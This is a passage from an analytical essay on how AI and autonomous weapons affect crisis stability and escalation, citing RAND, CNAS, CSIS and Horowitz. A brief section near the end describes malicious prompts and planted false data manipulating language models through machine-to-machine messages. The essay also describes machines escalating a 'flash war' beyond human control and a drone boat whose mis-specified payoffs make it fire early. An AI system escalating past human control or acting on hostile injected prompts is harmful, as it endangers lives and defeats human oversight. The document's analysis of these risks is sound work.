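| Enemy could retaliate harder | 0 | −80 | −100 | 80% |
| Enemy's forces are easy to find and destroy | 0 | −10 | −100 | 10% |
| Peace means slow defeat | −30 | −40 | −100 | 14% |

A crisis is strictly stable only if S is at least as high as F, so that a first strike is not worthwhile however likely an enemy attack seems. If S is lower than F, stability also depends on how high q can rise.

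### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling described a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will shoot first, and the burglar knows this and has the same reason to shoot.

Such fear can feed on itself. Suppose each side sees a 12 percent chance that the other will attack whatever happens, for example through a malfunction. Neither knows how high the other's fear of attack must be before it strikes first, but both think this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 60 percent. The chance that the other side's threshold is below 12 percent, so that a 12 percent fear would make it attack, is then 4 percent. Including this possibility raises the estimate to about 16 percent. The other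 side can work this out too, and its threshold is more likely to be below 16 percent than below 12. Repeating the step raises the estimate to 22, 33, 52, 86 and finally 100 percent, and both sides strike.

If the chance of a malfunction is 9 percent, the process never starts, because no possible threshold is that low. If survivable forces move the range of thresholds to between 30 and 80 percent, it doesn't start at 12 percent either. People would probably give up on this reasoning after a step or two, but a program could follow it to the end immediately. That could be disastrous when the initial risk is slightly above the lowest possible threshold, though it makes no difference when the risk is below all of them.

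### Speed, prediction and software updates

Speed affects both F and S. A side facing a machine-speed attack has less time to scatter its forces or reply, which worsens S, while its own surprise attack becomes more effective, which improves F. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), argues that merely deploying such weapons in a crisis could create pressure to strike first. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that leaders who fear losing a war very quickly may adopt launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack) or authorize lower commanders in advance to fire. Either choice leaves less time to catch a mistake. But speed can also give the person in charge more time to think, if software recognizes a missile launch a few minutes sooner.

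Better prediction of where the enemy's weapons are would lower both sides' thresholds. If drones could follow mobile missile launchers and underwater sensors could track submarines, F would improve for the side doing the tracking and S would get worse for its opponent. Horowitz doubts that AI alone can achieve this. A launcher can move while the attacker is still passing on its location, and small underwater drones have too little power and communicate too poorly to follow submarines reliably. However, a side's threshold will fall if it believes its forces are exposed, even if they are not.

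Hidden software updates mainly affect q. An army preparing to invade has to move troops and fuel, which usually takes days and shows up in satellite images. An update could turn a fleet of patrol drones into an attack force in seconds without changing its appearance, so a long record of peaceful patrols is less reassuring. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington research institute CNAS, warns that military power becomes harder to judge as more of it consists of software. It also says AI could make that power easier to judge by helping analysts see more of what an adversary has.

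### RAND's wargame

The wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* is one of the few attempts to play out such a crisis. It was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Junichi Fukuda describes the main moves in an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute.

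1. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy. China only watched.
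3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
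6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature." Before that, the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and no one would care.

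Fukuda attributes the escalation partly to confusion about what China's AI was trying to do, and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking a craft with nobody aboard. China may have thought sinking an empty ship carried little risk. This would be inadvertent escalation, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, defines as a deliberate act that crosses a red line the actor didn't know about. In accidental escalation, the actor never meant to commit the act.

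In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding looks at least as important a cause as speed, which RAND emphasizes. But because people played the role of the machines, the game mainly shows how experts expect such systems to behave.

According to Fukuda, RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, roughly the American and Japanese approach. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire, as was often the case on China's side. But their more cautious approach also left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

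If both sides used only machines, a clash at sea might kill nobody, so it would lack the loss of life that made the players treat this one as serious. People tend to recognize the first death as a threshold without having to agree on it, but a machine might sink a crewed submarine as readily as an empty one unless its designers had built in that threshold.

### Autonomy as a signal

In the exercises near the Senkakus, players used autonomy settings to signal resolve. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, explains how this might work. Suppose a defender blockades a coast with armed drones and switches them to autonomous mode, so they fire at anything that comes within a set distance. The attacker can then no longer hope that a nervous commander will let its fleet through.

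Sacks considers the threat most stable when the drones perform predictably and the attacker knows it. If the drones are unreliable but the attacker thinks they are reliable, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the attacker doesn't know it, the attacker has to guess. If they are unreliable and the attacker has no clear information about them, both sides are gambling, which Sacks calls brinkmanship.

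The most stable case is hard to reach without a human channel, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same until one of them fires. In RAND's wargame, China watched the exercises without attacking, but there is no sign that it would have attacked if humans had controlled the missile defenses, so the game doesn't settle whether the signal works.

Signaling restraint may be even harder. Laird argues that a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat a pause in the enemy's operations as an opening and attack harder. It could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. A designer could program the weapon to answer a pause with a pause, but an enemy that knew this could pause to reload without being fired on.

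### The flash-war warning

Paul Scharre, who wrote the autonomous weapons book *Army of None*, is among those who warn of a "flash war," in which machines escalate a conflict before people can intervene. CNAS describes how competition could lead to this even if nobody wanted it. Each military speeds up its decisions to keep pace with its rivals, until people can no longer follow the fighting and must hand control to machines. A misidentified target or a stray shot, both common in war, could then set off a chain of responses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the warning and adds that systems that each passed their own tests could still cause a catastrophe together.

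As with the trading programs, retaliation could keep escalating even if neither machine calculated that striking first was worthwhile, because each would only be responding to the last attack.

A machine may also use the wrong payoffs. CNAS gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," which a human officer can interpret but a simple program can't. Suppose the designers of an armed drone boat score it only on its own losses. It loses 10 if it fires first and 100 if the other boat does, so it fires once it puts the chance of an attack above 10 percent. Its government, which has secure forces elsewhere, would have waited until that chance passed 80 percent.

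James Johnson goes further in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, arguing that existing theories of deterrence don't apply in the age of AI. The drone-boat example is a reason to doubt this, because if the analyst uses the boat's payoffs instead of the government's, deterrence theory does predict that the boat will fire. But an opponent may have no way to learn those payoffs.

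### Does AI have to destabilize a crisis?

CSIS tested part of the warning in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players led "Green State" in a crisis with "Purple State," a nuclear-armed rival whose moves followed a script, over one of Green's allies. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other group did not know them. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' responses in the first round. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military measures.

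With so few players, only a very large difference was likely to show up. If the groups were about equal in size and each player counts once, an 80 percent chance of a significant result would have required roughly 25 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other to choose a given response. The players also made every decision for Green themselves. Those who didn't know Purple's AI capabilities turned more to diplomacy to resolve the uncertainty, which machines without a human channel cannot do.

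CSIS also replies on theoretical grounds that algorithms that reduce uncertainty should support deterrence, because many wars begin with a misjudgment. It adds that since wars are rare, a system that learns from past data should be slow to conclude that one is starting.

This second argument works in ordinary times. Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack was 0.1 percent before the alarm, it is only about 9 percent afterward, below the 40 percent threshold in the first example. But in a crisis the chance before the alarm might be 2 percent, and the same alarm raises it to about 67 percent. A side with vulnerable forces would strike, while a side with an 80 percent threshold would still wait.

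Horowitz gives another reason for thinking that stability depends on survivable forces. A government that fears losing its weapons at the start of a war may accept an unreliable machine because it is fast, while one that is confident it can retaliate after any attack has little to gain from risky automation. Horowitz suggests that this fear could tempt North Korea or Pakistan to automate, and that it may help explain Russia's interest in a nuclear-armed underwater drone. In that case, the states most ready to strike first would also have the least human checking.

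As people gain experience with a new military technology, Horowitz expects them to trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous, because operators stop looking for errors. But distrust is also risky, because operators might ignore a reliable system that could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz acknowledges there is no real evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces, so the argument remains a prediction. The argument is also most convincing for nuclear weapons. Two groups of drones meeting over disputed water may have no hidden reserve, and whichever fires first may destroy the other. Submarines can make the governments on each side more willing to wait, but the drones will hold fire only if their programming takes those submarines into account.

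### What human judgment adds

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the reports as a false alarm, and later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov drew on knowledge that wasn't part of the alarm. A program could have made the same inference, but only if a designer had programmed it to compare the number of missiles with the size of a plausible attack. Designers also have no record of real nuclear attacks on which to train an automated early warning system, so they have to use simulated ones, which contain only situations that somebody imagined. Still, Petrov could only decide what to report, and reporting an attack would not have launched anything by itself.

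There is also evidence from the same month against relying on people. *Army of None* notes that the Soviet military shot down a commercial airliner on 1 September 1983. The Korean plane had strayed off course, and all 269 people aboard died. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

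People can also fail because they trust a machine. If they approve everything it recommends, their review adds a delay but little judgment. Horowitz cites the American Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003 after people wrongly trusted the batteries' identification system. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't point out, and followed its advice even when other information showed it was wrong.

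### Use and regulation in late 2026

Targeting software is already in use in Ukraine and Russia. Armies also have automatic systems that shoot down rockets aimed at their vehicles, and some warships can run their missile defenses automatically. Computer networks may be next, since attacks there can move too fast for people to follow. Breaking Defense reports that the US Army's cyber command is working out when it might have to let AI agents act on their own.

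American policy allows autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a senior official can waive the requirement, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI.

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They had not decided whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have shown the most restraint on nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France, but not Russia, as having said they will not integrate AI into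 key decisions about nuclear use.

### Built-in delays

A delay built into the software restores the time that a hotline gives leaders, but not the chance to explain themselves. Suppose the alarm has raised a system's estimated probability of an attack to 67 percent, and the system waits for a second, independent sensor of the same quality. If that sensor detects nothing, the estimate drops back to 2 percent. If it also reports an attack, the estimate rises above 99 percent. In 1983, the Soviet ground radars that could have confirmed the satellites' warning found no missiles.

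An attacker can exploit a delay by completing a strike before it ends. If waiting ten minutes would worsen S from −50 to −100, it would cut the threshold from 80 to 40 percent. A delay is therefore safest for a side whose forces can survive an attack during it, as the Soviet insiders argued about Perimeter. A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, but neither side in a crisis can impose a pause on the other. Each would have to verify that the other's running code contained the delay and that no update had removed it.

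### Human approval

A government can also let its machines act alone up to a certain point and require human approval beyond it, for example before they fire on a crewed ship or launch a nuclear weapon. This restores some of the judgment that Petrov supplied, but the person approving the attack still can't ask the other side what happened.

An opponent can exploit the threshold for human approval by staying just below it. If only attacks on crewed ships need approval, the opponent can keep sinking unmanned ones, each too minor to involve a person, until the total losses are serious. It could also flood the approvers with false alarms so that they stop checking carefully, or cut their communications. The system then needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. Jamming could start a war if the system fires by default, or prevent retaliation if it holds fire.

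Horowitz proposes that states agree to keep a person in control of nuclear launches. Such an agreement would appeal least to the states that most need it, because a government that fears losing its leadership in the first minutes of a war may want automatic retaliation.

### Rules for encounters

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop encounters between their ships and aircraft from escalating. Horowitz suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would notify each other about deployments and share information about incidents. Rules could also set minimum distances between craft and forbid simulated attacks.

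Such rules would help machines interpret each other's behavior. A drone that comes within 500 meters might be attacking, scouting or lost, but if there is a 1,000-meter limit, it has clearly broken a rule. A system that has kept to the limit for months has given some evidence of its intentions. The rules would work best in peacetime. People would have to negotiate them beforehand and decide how much to disclose, since information that reassures an opponent can also help it plan an attack.

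An opponent can exploit an autonomous system that always follows the rules. Under navigation rules, when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right normally has to give way. A hostile captain could repeatedly approach an autonomous patrol boat from its right and force it out of disputed water without firing. If the boat may break the rule when it suspects such a trick, its behavior becomes less predictable, and predictability is much of the reason for having it follow rules. States could also blame deliberate violations on software errors.

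### Messages between machines

Authenticated messages would come closest to replacing a hotline. Each system would attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the receiver could confirm who sent the message. A system could then announce a red line, report an accident or propose that both sides withdraw.

A signature proves where a message came from, but not that it is true. The sender could make an apology believable by combining it with a visible sacrifice, such as a withdrawal. If a deliberate strike gains the sender 20 and the withdrawal loses it 25, striking and then falsely apologizing leaves it worse off. A side that had struck by mistake would still withdraw if it expected to lose more than 25 from retaliation. This works only if the other side can observe the withdrawal and estimate roughly how much the sender loses by it.

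Messages also give an adversary a way into the system. CNAS (2026) warns that malicious prompts can manipulate language models, and that enemies can plant false data for an AI system to find without having access to the system. A signed message from an enemy could contain a malicious prompt. The channel would be safer if it carried only a few fixed messages, such as "accident," "holding fire" and "withdrawing," and a simple program read them. An enemy could still steal the key and send a false message, or jam the channel just before an attack. Each side would therefore have to decide in advance how to interpret silence. If both treat silence as a warning of attack, an ordinary equipment failure could raise q on both sides at once.
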